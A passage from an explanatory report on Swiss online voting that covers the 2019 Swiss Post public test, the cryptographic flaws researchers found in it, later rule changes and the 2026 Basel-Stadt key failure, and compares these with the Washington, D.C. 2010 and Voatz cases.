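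The proposal kept the remaining checks. Swiss Post had nearly finished its completely verifiable system, and the plan was to certify it, publish its code and put it through a public test in early 2019. But the government clearly expected the system to pass.

### The public test of 2019

Swiss Post published the source code on 7 February 2019 and invited attacks from 25 February to 24 March. The test simulated a federal vote on the future system. The set-up matched the one planned for real votes, except that Swiss Post turned off a tool that blocks suspicious internet addresses so it wouldn't hinder participants.

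The federal government and the cantons contributed CHF 250,000. They hired SCRT, a Swiss security company, to register participants and assess their reports, while a committee of federal and cantonal officials supervised. Swiss Post offered rewards of CHF 100 to CHF 50,000 per report, up to CHF 150,000 in total. The top reward was for a way to manipulate votes undetected, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*.

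Participants could register anonymously and were protected from prosecution if they followed the rules. The rules allowed attacks only on Swiss Post's online voting infrastructure. They excluded attacks on the cantons' own systems, the printers of the voting papers and voters' computers, as well as attempts to trick people with false messages or overload the system. Critics objected that real attackers would not respect any of these limits.

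The Federal Chancellery's *Vote électronique* (2019), the final report on the test, gives these figures:

| Stage of participation | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered, from 137 countries | 3,186 |
| Logged in (people or teams) | 1,090 |
| Obtained voting papers for the test | 822 |
| Sent at least one report | 80 |
| Reports sent | 173 |
| Reports confirmed | 16 |

All 16 confirmed reports concerned departures from best practice, the lowest severity level, and Swiss Post paid a total of CHF 2,000 for them. Nobody broke into the infrastructure, changed a vote or found out how someone had voted.

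Publishing the source code exposed more serious problems. By 29 March, Swiss Post had received 84 reports about the code and accepted 28 of them, 3 of which were critical. If the authorities had invited attacks without publishing the code, they would have seen only 16 minor findings from four weeks of attacks by people from all over the world, and they would have had little reason not to approve the system.

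### First flaw: a false proof of an honest shuffle

Sarah Jamie Lewis of the Open Privacy Research Society in Canada, Olivier Pereira of the University of Louvain in Belgium and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne published the first critical flaw on 12 March, while the test was still running. The flaw concerned the step that separates votes from voters.

Votes arrive encrypted. Before decryption, four servers in turn shuffle them and encrypt them again, so that nobody can match a vote to a voter. A dishonest administrator could use this step to replace some of the votes. Each server therefore has to produce a proof that the votes it passes on are the same ones it received.

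The proof relies on commitments. The prover fixes a secret number before learning which question the proof has to answer, and must not be able to change it later. In simplified form, the prover commits to a number a by picking a random number r and publishing Hʳ × Gᵃ, where H and G are public numbers. This is secure as long as nobody knows how G and H are related.

Suppose, however, that an administrator knows that G = H⁵. A commitment to a = 3 with r = 10 is then H¹⁰ × H¹⁵ = H²⁵. A commitment to a = 1 with r = 20 is H²⁰ × H⁵, which is also H²⁵. The administrator can therefore commit to 3 and later claim to have committed to 1, and nobody can prove otherwise.

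Swiss Post's software generated these public numbers by picking secret exponents and raising a known number to each one. Anyone with the exponents can work out how the public numbers are related, so the security of the proof depended on the software deleting the exponents. An administrator who kept them could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed the auditors' check. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) published examples of such false proofs in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* for others to check.

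The attack could work in two ways. In one, the first server replaces votes, but the attacker must learn the random numbers used to encrypt them, perhaps through a virus on voters' computers. In the other, the last server alters votes without those numbers, but this works only with certain election settings. Auditors could not have caught either version by checking the proofs more carefully. To prevent both, the software had to generate the public numbers in a way that anyone could verify.

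Lewis and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone had introduced the flaw deliberately. To them, it looked like the work of well-meaning programmers who did not fully understand the security assumptions of a complicated method. They added that someone planting a back door would also want it to look like an accident.

### Second flaw: a false proof of decryption

After the shuffle, the servers decrypt the votes and must prove that they did so correctly. In the original form of this proof, an examiner asks a random question that the prover can reliably answer only if the claim is true. Voting software replaces the examiner with a hash function, which turns any data into an unpredictable number. The software feeds the claim into the function and uses the resulting number as the question.

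Calculating the question from the claim is safe only if the calculation includes the whole claim, so that any change to the claim produces a new question. Swiss Post's software left out part of the encrypted vote, so a dishonest administrator could calculate the question first and then choose the omitted part to suit the answer.

*How not to prove your election outcome* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 25 March 2019) showed that an attacker could use this to turn valid votes into nonsense, which the system would not count. The attack was weaker than the first because it could not turn a "yes" into a "no". Reversing a result of 51,000 to 49,000 would take 2,001 spoiled votes from the winning side, but only 1,001 switched ones. The attacker also needed to know the random numbers used to encrypt the votes.

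Swiss Post said the spoiled votes would have revealed the error during the count, because its system does not allow invalid votes. Lewis and colleagues agreed that somebody would probably notice a problem, but the formal verification would still pass. Officials would face a result that the software's design treated as impossible, and they might be unable to find the culprit without exposing how some people had voted.

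The Federal Chancellery took the flaw seriously despite these limits. Its spokesman, René Lenzin, said that universal verifiability, the "heart of the system", had not worked and that Swiss Post had failed to meet the legal requirements, according to Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system*.

### Third flaw: the right code for a spoiled vote

The first two flaws affected a system that nobody had yet used in a real vote. The third also affected the older system, which Basel-Stadt, Fribourg, Neuchâtel and Thurgau had used since 2016 and which was supposed to provide individual verifiability.

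Haines, Lewis and colleagues explain the attack in *How not to prove your election outcome*, a longer paper with the same title as the March report. The voter's computer must prove that the encrypted vote matches the codes it requests, but this proof also left part of the claim out of the calculation. A virus could therefore send a nonsense vote and still obtain the right codes. The voter would see that the codes on the screen matched the paper sheet and confirm the vote, which would be found invalid at the count.

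Swiss Post ruled out any manipulation of earlier votes, because decryption would always have revealed the invalid ones. That is a good argument about this attack if the cantons had looked for invalid votes and found none, but it cannot rule out attacks that use another flaw. The Chancellery was more cautious, saying it had no indication of manipulation.

Haines and colleagues found other weaknesses in the new system's codes. One arose because the voter's computer proved only that the product of its answers was correct, not each answer. Suppose the software represents "yes" and "no" on the main question by 2 and 3, and the voter's answer to a minor question by 5. The voter wants to send 2 and 5, but a virus sends 3 and 5 and then requests codes for 2 and 7.5, because both pairs multiply to 15. The voter would see the right code for the main question and an invalid or missing one for the minor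 question.

It was unclear whether this would work, because the older version of the software refused to return any codes if one was invalid. A more dangerous attack could turn a "yes" into a "no" while still showing the voter all the right codes. It needed a virus on the voter's computer, a compromised server component and rigged numbers for the answers on the ballot. Haines and colleagues believed that future versions would prevent the rigging, but the underlying procedure made the attack possible, and they knew of no change to it.

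### The researchers stayed outside the official test

Federal law gave anyone the right to examine, modify and run the published code and to publish studies of it, but Swiss Post required people to accept terms of use before they could see the code. The terms barred them from publishing a flaw until 45 days after the last communication with the system's owners about it. Someone who reported a flaw on 12 March could not have published it before 26 April, a month after the test ended, and every further exchange would have restarted the 45 days.

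Critics said these terms unlawfully restricted the right to study the code. They also complained that the code was hard to read and poorly documented. The Chancellery asked Swiss Post to review and change its terms.

Lewis, Pereira and Teague never enrolled in the official test. They downloaded the code from an unofficial source, and researchers with official access confirmed that it was genuine. Lewis (2019) explained in a talk that October that the three had decided not to sign any non-disclosure agreement and had contacted Swiss Post as a courtesy. They later agreed with the Chancellery and Swiss Post on when to announce their findings.

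None of the three critical flaws counted as a finding of the official test, because nobody had demonstrated them by attacking the running system. A participant who knew about the first flaw could hardly have demonstrated it that way, since exploiting it required control of a server inside Swiss Post. The test was therefore badly suited to examining universal verifiability, which is mainly meant to protect the vote from people who already control such a server.

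The public test may still have helped indirectly. The Federal Chancellery suspects that media coverage of it encouraged more people to analyse the code. Haines and colleagues credit the Swiss publication rule for the discoveries, and doubt that systems in countries without such a rule are any safer. Software used for a state election in New South Wales, Australia, also had one of the weaknesses.

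### Why had earlier examinations missed the flaws?

Swiss Post described the published code as certified, so accredited examiners had already approved code that contained these flaws. According to Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified*, someone had identified the first flaw in 2017, but Scytl had not fully corrected it. Evidently no later check confirmed that the fix was complete.

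Scytl also had a formal security proof for its system. Lewis and colleagues had no reason to think that the proof contained an error, but it assumed that the shuffle was secure and did not cover how the software generated the public numbers, so it could not rule out a flaw in either. The second flaw involved a decryption proof. The document with the security proof described a version that appeared to be correct, but the specification and the software used a different one.

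The way certification was arranged may have contributed. The cantons commissioned the examinations either themselves or through the system's operator. An examiner hired by the operator may be honest but has less reason to search for flaws than a researcher who can build a reputation by finding them. In 2020, outside experts advised the authorities to have the federal government or an independent committee commission the examinations.

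The first flaw was not especially hard to find for people with the right knowledge. Thomas Haines, then at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and Rolf Haenni of Bern University of Applied Sciences each found it independently of Lewis's team, so it would probably have come to light even if her team had never obtained the code.

The researchers may not have found most of the serious flaws. In their first report, Lewis and colleagues stressed that they had examined only one critical part of a highly complex system. By the second, they had broken both main parts of the proof of a correct count in a few weeks, working on it for only a small fraction of their time. Three critical findings after so little work suggest that more flaws remained.

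The graduated rules also had a gap, as the older system shows. They required publication of the source code only for completely verifiable systems, which had no cap. A system at a lower level could run for years without publication, on the reasoning that the cap limited the damage. The third flaw came to light only because the new system had it too. If Swiss Post had designed the new system from scratch, the flaw might have remained in the older one for much longer.

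### Swiss Post withdraws its system

On 29 March 2019, Swiss Post announced that it would not offer online voting for the national vote on 19 May. It said it would correct the code and have independent experts review it again. The Chancellery said it would review its licensing and certification procedures.

The third flaw was decisive because it affected the check that voters in the four cantons relied on. After the first flaw, on 12 March, those cantons could have continued, because their older system did not use the faulty shuffle proof.

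The suspension covered only Swiss Post's system. Aargau, Bern, Geneva, Lucerne, St Gallen and Vaud used Geneva's system, which did not have the third flaw. Swissinfo reported that these cantons had permission to use it on 19 May. But Geneva's system had not been through the 2019 public test, so the fact that no one had found a comparable flaw in it was weaker evidence that it was safe.

The Chancellery then commissioned three independent reviews of Swiss Post's older system, and the reviewers included some of the people who had exposed the flaws. Teague and Pereira carried out one review, and Haenni and two colleagues another, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*.

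### Geneva leaves for other reasons

Geneva decided to give up its online voting system before the flaws in Swiss Post's became public. In November 2018 it announced that it would stop developing the system and run it until February 2020 at the latest. It said a single canton should not have to develop, operate and pay for such a large and complex IT system. In June 2019 it shut the system down with immediate effect.

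Geneva had been working on a completely verifiable version and published the unfinished code in 2019. Researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences completed the parts most important for security and released them for anyone to use in 2020.

Strict requirements may have reduced the number of providers, because they make a system more expensive to offer, and an operator that cannot afford to meet them may leave instead of staying at a lower cap. Geneva's departure left Swiss Post as the only provider, so any serious flaw in its system could now end online voting in the whole country.

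### The Federal Council drops its plan

On 26 June 2019 the Federal Council decided not to make online voting a regular way to vote for the time being, and asked the Chancellery to redesign the trials with the cantons. In the consultation on its proposal, 19 cantons and the Conference of Cantonal Governments had supported regular online voting. Most political parties also supported it in principle, but those parties generally thought it was too early.

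Lewis, in *Evoting security research*, attributes the decision to her team's disclosures. The Federal Chancellery cites the consultation first, then says the decision also took account of what had happened to the two systems. The consultation had opened in December and was still open when the flaws became public in March, so they probably influenced it too, but nobody can say how many respondents would otherwise have been ready to go ahead.

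In July, Swiss Post permanently withdrew its older system to concentrate on the completely verifiable one. Geneva's system was also gone, so no Swiss citizen could vote online in the national elections that October.

### Was it a success or a failure?

Swiss Post presented the affair as a successful test. In its March announcement, *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019), it said it had published the code and invited attacks in order to find such errors. It also pointed out that an attacker exploiting the first flaw would have had to take control of its protected infrastructure and get help from several insiders.

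The need for insiders is a poor defence, however. Complete verifiability was the government's reason for removing the cap, and it was supposed to work even if most of the server side was compromised. If voters have to trust Swiss Post's staff and its protection against intruders, they have only the kind of security that the rules allowed for a limited share of voters.

Opponents of online voting said the first flaw had permanently undermined trust in it and announced a popular initiative for a five-year moratorium, as Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting* reported. They needed 100,000 signatures within 18 months to force a national vote. The Organisation of the Swiss Abroad, by contrast, called the suspension a denial of the democratic rights of citizens abroad, for whom postal voting can be difficult. Some people with disabilities also lost a way to vote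 without help.

The required testing prevented the worst outcome, because researchers found the flaws in the new system before anyone had used it in a real vote. Once the system was approved, the law would have allowed every voter in a canton to use it. Without the duty to publish the code, the government might well have removed the cap based on a broken proof. Voters using the older system, however, had relied on a faulty check for about three years. There were few of them, but the cap may have had little to do with that, and it did nothing to reveal the flaw.

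The Federal Chancellery called the attack test a success but acknowledged that the most valuable reports had come from people examining the code, and it recommended considering rewards for such reports. Instead of another four-week test, the experts consulted in 2020 preferred a permanent bug bounty or events where people examine the system together. When the government redesigned the trials, it also stopped treating complete verifiability as a reason to remove the cap. Under the rules in force since 2022, even completely verifiable systems may serve no more than 30% of a canton's voters and 10% of the country's.

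## What changed when Swiss online voting resumed, and what failed in Basel in 2026?

Some Swiss citizens have been able to vote online again since June 2023. Every canton now has the same cap, and independent experts examine the software for the federal government. No manipulation of an online vote has come to light since the restart. In March 2026, however, the canton of Basel-Stadt could not open its electronic ballot box, and 2,048 votes went uncounted.

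### Two permissions

Under the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Ordinance on Political Rights*, a canton needs a basic licence from the Federal Council, which covers several ballots, and then the Chancellery's authorisation for each ballot. If the Chancellery refuses and the canton disagrees, the Federal Council decides, so a political body can overrule a technical objection.

A canton's first licence covers at most five ballots. After at least five trials in a row without problems, the Federal Council may grant a licence for a longer fixed period. Elections to the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, always need a special licence.

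Five ballots without a serious failure are weak evidence of reliability. A canton with a 10% chance of serious failure in each ballot would still have a 59% chance of completing its first five without one. The rule probably does more to give officials practice than to detect rare faults.

The count also does not seem to restart when the system changes. Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau, the three cantons that resumed in 2023, had all held trials with older systems before 2019. Their new licences ran until May 2025 and covered six federal votes, one more than a canton new to online voting would get.

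### A cap that no longer depends on security

The government now allows only completely verifiable systems, and all of them are subject to the lowest of the old caps, 30% of a canton's voters and 10% of the country's. According to the Federal Chancellery, the Federal Council chose this cap to emphasize that online voting is still a trial.

The Chancellery must regularly consider whether to ask the Federal Council to change these limits. It is supposed to look at the cantons' current and planned use of online voting, the political environment, the stability of the trials and public trust. The limits aren't tied to any particular test result or failure. Security examinations determine whether a canton may use a system at all, but officials decide how many people it may serve.

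This avoids the mistake of 2018, when the government planned to drop the cap because of a security property that the software turned out not to have. But officials could raise the cap because online voting is popular, without new evidence that it is safe.

Cantons choose how to stay within their 30% cap. Some offer online voting only in a few pilot communes, while others ask voters to register and count only those who do toward the cap. Graubünden will offer it in 48 of its 100 communes from February 2027, giving about 66% of its voters access, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026). This stays within the cap if no more than about 45% of those with access sign up.

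### Independent examiners and a permanent bounty

The Chancellery now commissions most of the examinations itself. The examiners must be independent of whoever they examine. Examinations must take place before a canton uses a new system, after any fundamental change and at regular intervals, with a full review every two to three years.

The new examination delayed the restart, as a test gate should if a system is not ready. The Chancellery launched the examination in July 2021. In their first reports, in April 2022, the examiners found that Swiss Post had improved its system significantly but still had more work to do, some of it substantial, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Media releases*. The examiners essentially finished in January 2023, and the Federal Council licensed the first three cantons that March.

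Cantons must also ensure that the source code and documentation are published, along with evidence that the programs in use were built from that code. Without this evidence, researchers might spend months checking code that no election uses.

The 23 experts the authorities consulted in 2020 had good reason to prefer a standing bug bounty, or hackathons where people examine the system together, to a single public test. Specialists who read the code, as they did in 2019, may need more than four weeks. A standing bounty gives them that time and covers versions released after a test has ended. At a hackathon, they can ask the developers what badly documented code is meant to do.

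The new rules required a standing bug bounty and kept the public attack test, which Swiss Post has held every year since 2022.

The Federal Chancellery reported estimates that the first changes under these requirements, in 2021 and 2022, would cost all cantons together CHF 1.2–1.5 million. Later changes would cost them CHF 3.4–4.1 million and add CHF 0.9–1.1 million a year to running costs. The federal government expected to spend about CHF 1.25 million in the first stage, with the examinations among its main expenses.

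About 60,000 people could vote online in March 2026, so an extra CHF 1 million a year would cost about CHF 17 per person. If the country reached its 10% cap, or roughly 560,000 people, the cost would fall to less than CHF 2 each. The cantons therefore have a financial reason to expand, regardless of the test results.

### What have the newer public tests found?

| Programme | Reports | Main findings | Paid |
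|---|---|---|---|
| Public test, 2025 | 26 | none about cryptography or source code | €500 |
| Public test, July 2026 | 85 | 6 confirmed, 1 of high severity | about CHF 38,000 |
| Standing bug bounty, 2021 to March 2026 | 1,108 | 6 of high severity | €244,900 |

The bounty figures come from the Swiss Federal Chancellery's current assessment of the risks of online voting, *Risikobeurteilung Vote électronique der Bundeskanzlei 2026-2* (2026). Nobody had broken into the system in any of the annual tests before that assessment, including those of 2024 and 2025. The 2026 results come from Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026).

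The 2025 result is hard to interpret because participants sent no reports about the cryptography or the source code, where researchers had found the worst flaws in 2019. Specialists may have looked there and found nothing, or few of them may have taken part. A year later, the same kind of test found a high-severity flaw. The 2025 participants had missed it, unless it was new or lay outside what they could examine.

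The Swiss Federal Chancellery also lists a shortage of qualified independent experts among the five risks that need special attention.

### A slow restart

The following figures show how many people received voting papers for online voting in some of the ballots since the restart:

| Ballot | Residents | Swiss abroad | Share of national electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1,248 | 25,494 | 0.48% |
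| June 2024 | 6,223 | 26,367 | 0.58% |
| February 2025 | 13,023 | 26,674 | 0.71% |
| November 2025 | 27,790 | 27,338 | 0.98% |
| March 2026, without Basel-Stadt | 32,158 | 17,264 | 0.87% |

Citizens abroad, who don't count towards the cap, made up 95% of the first group because Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau enrol them automatically. The residents admitted in November 2025 were about 0.5% of the national electorate, a twentieth of what the cap allows.

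Graubünden joined in March 2024, Lucerne in September 2026 and Neuchâtel in November 2026. For Neuchâtel's first online ballot since 2019, 19,115 people, or 16.5% of its voters, had registered to vote online. The ordinance lets a canton start with as many voters as the cap allows, but the Federal Council can set a lower limit in the licence. Geneva, which gave up its own system in 2019, now wants to resume online voting with Swiss Post's system, according to Inside IT's *Genf will E-Voting-Versuche wieder aufnehmen* (2026).

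### The ballot box that would not open

Five other cantons describe in the Canton of Neuchâtel's *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026) how they protect the key to the ballot box. Before each vote, officials generate two random passwords, one for the administrators who run the online vote and one for an electoral commission that oversees them. Decrypting the votes requires both passwords, so neither group can open the box alone.

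Each password has 50 characters so that nobody can memorise it. Each group keeps its password on three USB sticks that open only with a PIN. After ten wrong PINs, a stick destroys its data. These precautions protect the secrecy of the vote, but they mean that if all copies of one password are lost, neither Swiss Post nor the federal government can recover the votes.

On 5 March 2026, three days before a federal vote, Basel-Stadt told the other authorities that it might have lost access to the administrators' password. It informed the public the next day, when the online ballot box held about 1,800 votes, according to Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt*. The box held 2,048 when it closed at noon on 7 March, so roughly 250 people voted online after the canton had said that their votes would probably not count. If the canton had closed the box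 at once, some of them might have voted by another method, although there was little time to send a ballot from abroad.

IT specialists tried several times to read the sticks and failed, according to PCtipp's *E-Voting-Panne im Kanton Basel-Stadt* (2026). The canton's official results, *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 8. März 2026* (2026), record the 2,048 votes as unreadable and uncounted.

Accounts differ on how many sticks failed. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reported that all the keys to the box failed, while Watson's *Nach Panne* (2026) mentioned a single stick as the suspected cause. The Grand Council of Basel-Stadt, the canton's parliament, received a question about which account was correct and whether there had been a backup.

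If each of three sticks had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail together about once in a million ballots. A shared cause is far more likely, such as a defect in the model, a mistake in setting up all the sticks, or an act by someone with access to all of them. According to SRF's *E-Voting-Panne*, cybersecurity expert Stefan Rothenbühler strongly suspected that something had gone wrong locally in the Basel offices. He said people who handle electronic keys often forget an expiry date. Florian Moser, another expert, said that even an association of cryptography researchers had recently had to cancel an internal election because a key was lost.

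### Suspension and inquiries

On 10 March 2026, the government of the Canton of Basel-Stadt suspended its online voting trial until the end of the year and put funding from 2027 onwards on hold. Under a 2025 proposal, the canton had planned to extend online voting to 30% of its voters in summer 2026 and fund it until 2036.

The canton also ordered an external analysis, and the public prosecutor opened a criminal case. According to Swissinfo, investigators had found indications that justified an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, which is a reason to investigate but not a finding of guilt. The canton had said at first that nothing pointed to manipulation by third parties. Both statements could be true, because fraud by an insider would not be manipulation by a third party.

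On 9 June, the other cantons were still waiting for the external analysis. Neither its findings nor the outcome of the criminal case appears to be public, so it is unclear whether Basel's problem was an accident, negligence or sabotage.

On 17 March, the cantonal government accepted a complaint from a Swiss citizen living in Alsace, France, and found that it had violated her political rights. She appealed because she also wanted the government to address whether the State Chancellery had breached its duty of care. Inside IT reported at the end of November that the Federal Supreme Court had ruled her appeal inadmissible because she had already obtained the finding she had asked for. The court therefore did not examine the duty of care. Basel's trials were still suspended at that point.

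### Had anyone checked for this?

The danger was well known. The ordinance requires cantons to guarantee that no votes are irretrievably lost before officials validate the result. The five cantons say they had analysed the risk of losing a password and designed their procedures accordingly, with three sticks for each password and a test decryption before voting began.

For this test, officials opened one of the administrators' sticks and one of the commission's. They also tried the PINs several times. But voting lasts three to four weeks, so a successful test is weak evidence that a stick will still work at the end. After the Basel failure, the cantons rewrote their instructions so that officials confirm, on the day they prepare the vote, that every backup works.

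The published code and the annual attacks on Swiss Post's servers could hardly have exposed a faulty USB stick in a safe in Basel. Complete verifiability does not help either, because it shows whether anyone has altered the votes but cannot make unreadable votes readable.

Independent examinations are supposed to cover how a system is operated as well as its software. The Swiss Federal Chancellery lists them as a safeguard against security flaws in the system, but not against the loss of votes already cast. For that risk, it relies on measures including rules that require two people to act together, trustworthy staff, crisis exercises and the cap.

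The Chancellery updated this assessment after the failure but concluded that the situation had not changed significantly since January. With the safeguards in place, it rates the loss of votes as unlikely and does not include it among the five risks that need special attention. It mentions the system's provider going out of business and the deliberate destruction of votes or of the means to decrypt them as examples of causes, but does not mention a storage device that stops working.

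A rough calculation suggests that low rating is optimistic. If all four cantons took part in every federal ballot open to them, they had held 38 cantonal online votes by March 2026, including Basel's failed one. At one failure in 38, five cantons voting four times a year would have such a failure about every two years. One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the new safeguards should lower it. But Basel had held nine online votes without a serious problem before its tenth failed.

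### The people the cap does not count

Since 2022, voters who need help to vote because of a disability have been exempt from the cap, as Swiss citizens abroad already were. The Federal Chancellery says online voting is aimed especially at these groups and the limits should not stop cantons from including them. Both groups have more to gain than most people, since a postal ballot from abroad may arrive late and a blind voter may have to tell a helper how to vote.

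In Basel, about 10,300 citizens abroad and 30 voters with disabilities could vote online, and all 2,048 uncounted votes came from these two groups. A cap of 5% or even zero would have made no difference, because neither group counted towards it. These voters had the most to gain from online voting, and they often have the fewest other ways to vote.

A cap is well suited to this kind of failure. A stick is no more likely to fail with 20,000 votes in the box than with 2,000, but if it does fail, ten times as many people lose their votes. On 6 March, the votes in Basel's electronic box made up 3.4% of all votes received by then. If the planned expansion had already raised that share to 30%, the loss would have been about nine times as large.

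The canton could also limit the damage without excluding anyone, such as by using several electronic ballot boxes with separate passwords. That would help only if staff did not make the same mistake with all of them.

Uncounted votes also threaten a result less than switched votes do, and officials knew immediately how many votes had been lost. The federal results were too clear for those votes to have changed them.

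### Should the other cantons have stopped?

The Swiss Federal Chancellery said on 11 March that it saw no specific reason to question further trials, but that every canton with online voting should re-examine how it protects its decryption keys. On 17 April it authorised Graubünden, St Gallen and Thurgau to offer online voting in June. The three cantons had reviewed their procedures by then, and the Chancellery considered a repeat of the Basel failure very unlikely.

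There were good reasons to let the other three cantons continue. The failure affected only Basel, and they had never had trouble with their own sticks. They still decided to replace the sticks and to store an extra copy of the administrators' password on an offline computer in a safe, which officials could use if the sticks failed as they had in Basel. A general suspension would have taken online voting away from more than 17,000 citizens abroad, some of whom can hardly vote in time by post. The cantons also argued that a trial exists to gain experience and improve procedures.

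However, the Chancellery decided before anyone had explained the failure. The extra copy protects against a broken stick, but the administrators are responsible for both the sticks and the safe that holds the computer. The safe is supposed to open only when two people act together. If an insider in Basel got around a similar rule, an extra copy in the same kind of safe may not help much.

The review was not independent either, because the cantons carried it out with Swiss Post, the Chancellery and the federal cybersecurity office. They devoted two workshops to it. According to the Canton of Neuchâtel, the reviewers found no new threats and concluded that the procedures work if people follow them. But nobody outside the inquiries knows whether the staff in Basel had followed them, and if they had, the procedures were not enough to prevent the failure.

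On balance, letting the three cantons continue with about the same number of voters seems reasonable. The extra copy deals with the simplest explanation of the failure, and any loss would have been small and visible. The case for expanding was weaker, but St Gallen added another commune in June, and Lucerne and Neuchâtel joined in the autumn. Graubünden has since announced its largest expansion so far. The authorities could have kept the number of voters steady until the external analysis was available, with little effect on the people who already voted online.

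## Which other digital systems were stopped, or not stopped, after a limited trial or public test?

Washington, D.C. abandoned online ballot return in 2010, shortly before real voting was due to begin, because a university team had taken over the system in a public test. West Virginia dropped a voting app in 2020 after outside researchers found flaws in it. The UK abandoned a contact-tracing app that it had tried on the Isle of Wight. A public test in 2019 also exposed serious flaws in Moscow's online voting system, but the city patched them and held the vote on schedule.

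None of the four systems seems to have had a test it had to pass before expanding, as Switzerland's did, so officials decided what a bad result meant only after seeing it. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update without any stages, and it crashed millions of Windows computers.

### Washington, D.C., 2010

The city's Board of Elections and Ethics wanted to let military and overseas voters use a website in the general election of November 2010. Voters would log in with a PIN sent by post, download a blank ballot, fill it in and upload it. They could also print the ballot and return it by post.

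Before collecting real votes, the board held a mock election, published the source code and a network diagram, and invited anyone to attack the system. In *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System*, Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues (2012) describe how their University of Michigan team used this material.

After a few hours of reading, they found an error in the code that encrypted uploaded ballots. To encrypt a ballot, the server ran a command that included the file's extension, which the voter could choose. If the extension contained a command, the server ran that too. The programmers could have prevented this by putting the file's name in single quotation marks instead of double ones.

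Within 48 hours of the start, the team had almost complete control of the election server. They replaced every ballot on it with one of their own and changed the software to replace later ballots too. They could also tell how nearly everyone had voted, partly because the server had kept unencrypted copies. Then they removed the traces of their work from the logs.

The server used for the mock election also held a 937-page file of letters to the real voters, including their PINs. Anyone who broke in could have used the PINs to vote as those people in the real election, and the board would not have had time to mail new ones.

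The team found a second way in through a device for managing network equipment, which still had the default password from its manual. They used it to record passwords as administrators typed them. Officials later said that the equipment the team reached this way was not meant to be part of the trial, but it was about to go into the city's core network, which would carry real election traffic. Computers in Iran, China, India and New Jersey were trying to guess passwords on the same device. The team thought these were routine attacks unrelated to the election, and blocked them.

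### How long did the intrusion go unnoticed?

The Michigan team deliberately left a clue by making the "Thank You" page play the university's fight song after a voter cast a ballot. Officials took the servers down about 36 hours after the attack ended.

City officials confirmed to Wolchok and colleagues that they had discovered the break-in only because of the tune. Somebody on a mailing list that officials followed had asked what it was, and somebody else had recognised it. The city's intrusion detection device missed the attack because it could not read the encrypted traffic that carried it. A real attacker would not have played a song, so a quiet intrusion might well have lasted through the election.

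The team was watching the server room through two webcams that had no password, so they knew that nobody had noticed. When officials found out, the body language of the people in the room changed.

### What the city decided

Officials halted the test five days early, citing "usability issues", and decided not to let voters return ballots online in November. Overseas voters could still download a blank ballot and post it.

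This decision was fast and sensible, but it depended heavily on luck. The board had announced the starting date only three days in advance. In *J. Alex Halderman Testimony to D.C. City Council on Internet Voting Hack*, Halderman (2010) said that, as far as he knew, his was the only team seriously engaged throughout the test. The server's logs showed only a few simple attempts by others. If the short notice left a 50% chance that such a team would be free, the test had little more than a 50% chance of exposing a flaw that specialists could find in a few hours. Without that team, the board would probably have found no flaw and opened the system to voters.

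The schedule was also too tight, since the test was due to end three days before real voters could log in. That would have left almost no time to assess a less obviously disastrous flaw, let alone repair it. Wolchok and colleagues suspect that unclear legal protection also kept other testers away. They praise the board for holding the test and for publishing the code, since a determined attacker could have obtained it anyway.

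### West Virginia and Voatz

In its 2018 primary, West Virginia let military and overseas voters from two counties vote with Voatz, a smartphone app from a private company in Boston. For the general election that November, the state offered the app to all 55 counties and 24 accepted, according to Mistich, a reporter for West Virginia Public Broadcasting. The Secretary of State reported that 144 voters in 31 countries had voted with the app and called the effort a success.

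Voatz reported that people had cast more than 80,000 votes on its mobile voting platform in over 50 elections since 2016. *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020), a security audit by Trail of Bits, repeats this figure and adds that four earlier security assessments had not settled the public's doubts. Past use could not settle them either, because attackers may ignore a small trial.

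Voatz declined to publish a formal description of its system, saying it had to protect its intellectual property. When a University of Michigan researcher analysed its running app in 2018, the company reported this to the authorities, and the FBI investigated.

Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a way round the problem. Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, in *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*, explain that they downloaded the public Android app, worked out how it communicated and built an imitation of the company's server. They never attacked the real server, which would have raised legal and ethical problems. They found these weaknesses:

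- An attacker in full control of a voter's phone could switch off the app's malware detection with a few lines of code, then send a different vote while the screen showed the voter's own choice.
- The app protected its stored data with a PIN of exactly eight digits. A laptop could try every possible PIN in about two days and recover the voter's login details and voting history.
- Whoever controlled the company's server could change votes before they reached the blockchain, a shared record that is supposed to be impossible to alter.
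- Someone who merely watched the network traffic might be able to work out how a person had voted.

The app also had a scanner, apparently meant to let voters check their votes, but it only displayed a message that this was not yet supported.

The researchers could not see the real server, so they had to guess how it worked. They made assumptions that favoured Voatz, for example that the blockchain was secure, and the attacks still worked. This is a reasonable way to test a system without its owner's cooperation, but it could not reveal flaws found only on the server.

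About two weeks after the analysis came out, West Virginia decided not to use Voatz in its May primary, as Collier (2020) reported on 28 February. Specter and colleagues report that a county in Washington State also dropped the app. Government Technology's *West Virginia Pauses Use of Voatz Voting App Cites Security* reported that West Virginia's lawyer, Donald Kersey, said Voatz could return if the company's answers satisfied the security community. This was close to requiring the app to pass a test before it could return, but nobody said who would speak for the security community.

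West Virginia did not stop online voting, however. It switched to Democracy Live's OmniBallot and at the same time extended electronic voting to people with physical disabilities. Route Fifty (2020) reported that voters could return their ballots through an online portal and that each vote would produce a paper ballot for audits. But if an attacker changes a vote before it is printed, the paper will show the wrong vote too.

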